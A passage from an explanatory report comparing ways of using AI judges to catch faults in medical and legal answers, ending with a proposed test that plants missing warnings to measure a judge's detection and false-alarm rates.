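| Wrong short fact | Works if a criterion covers it | Works well if up to date | Unproven: the best results came from exam questions with known answers |
| Missing warning or deadline | Works well if the expert foresaw it | Works if the reference includes it | Poor in the most direct test |
| Dangerous advice nobody foresaw | Likely to miss it | May reveal a contradiction | Unknown |
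| Law that doesn't support the argument | Marking criteria weren't enough for GPT-4o | The correct analysis wasn't enough for GPT-4o | No reason to expect better |
| Wording that patients can't follow | Can check for plain words | Little help | Stricter than both physicians and patients in one study |

In the case of the woman with the sore calf, a rubric is the best substitute for an expert, because physicians know in advance which warnings the answer must contain. A legal service could write similar rubrics for common claims with fixed deadlines, one for each jurisdiction. A model could then check thousands of answers for missing warnings or deadlines, and lawyers could spend their time on unusual cases and on whether the cited law supports the advice.

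A developer who wants to rely on an AI judge for safety should first test it on answers with known faults. A physician could remove the essential warning from 100 sound answers and mix them with 100 intact ones. The altered answers would let the developer estimate the judge's detection rate to within about 10 percentage points, and the intact ones would show how often it raises false alarms.
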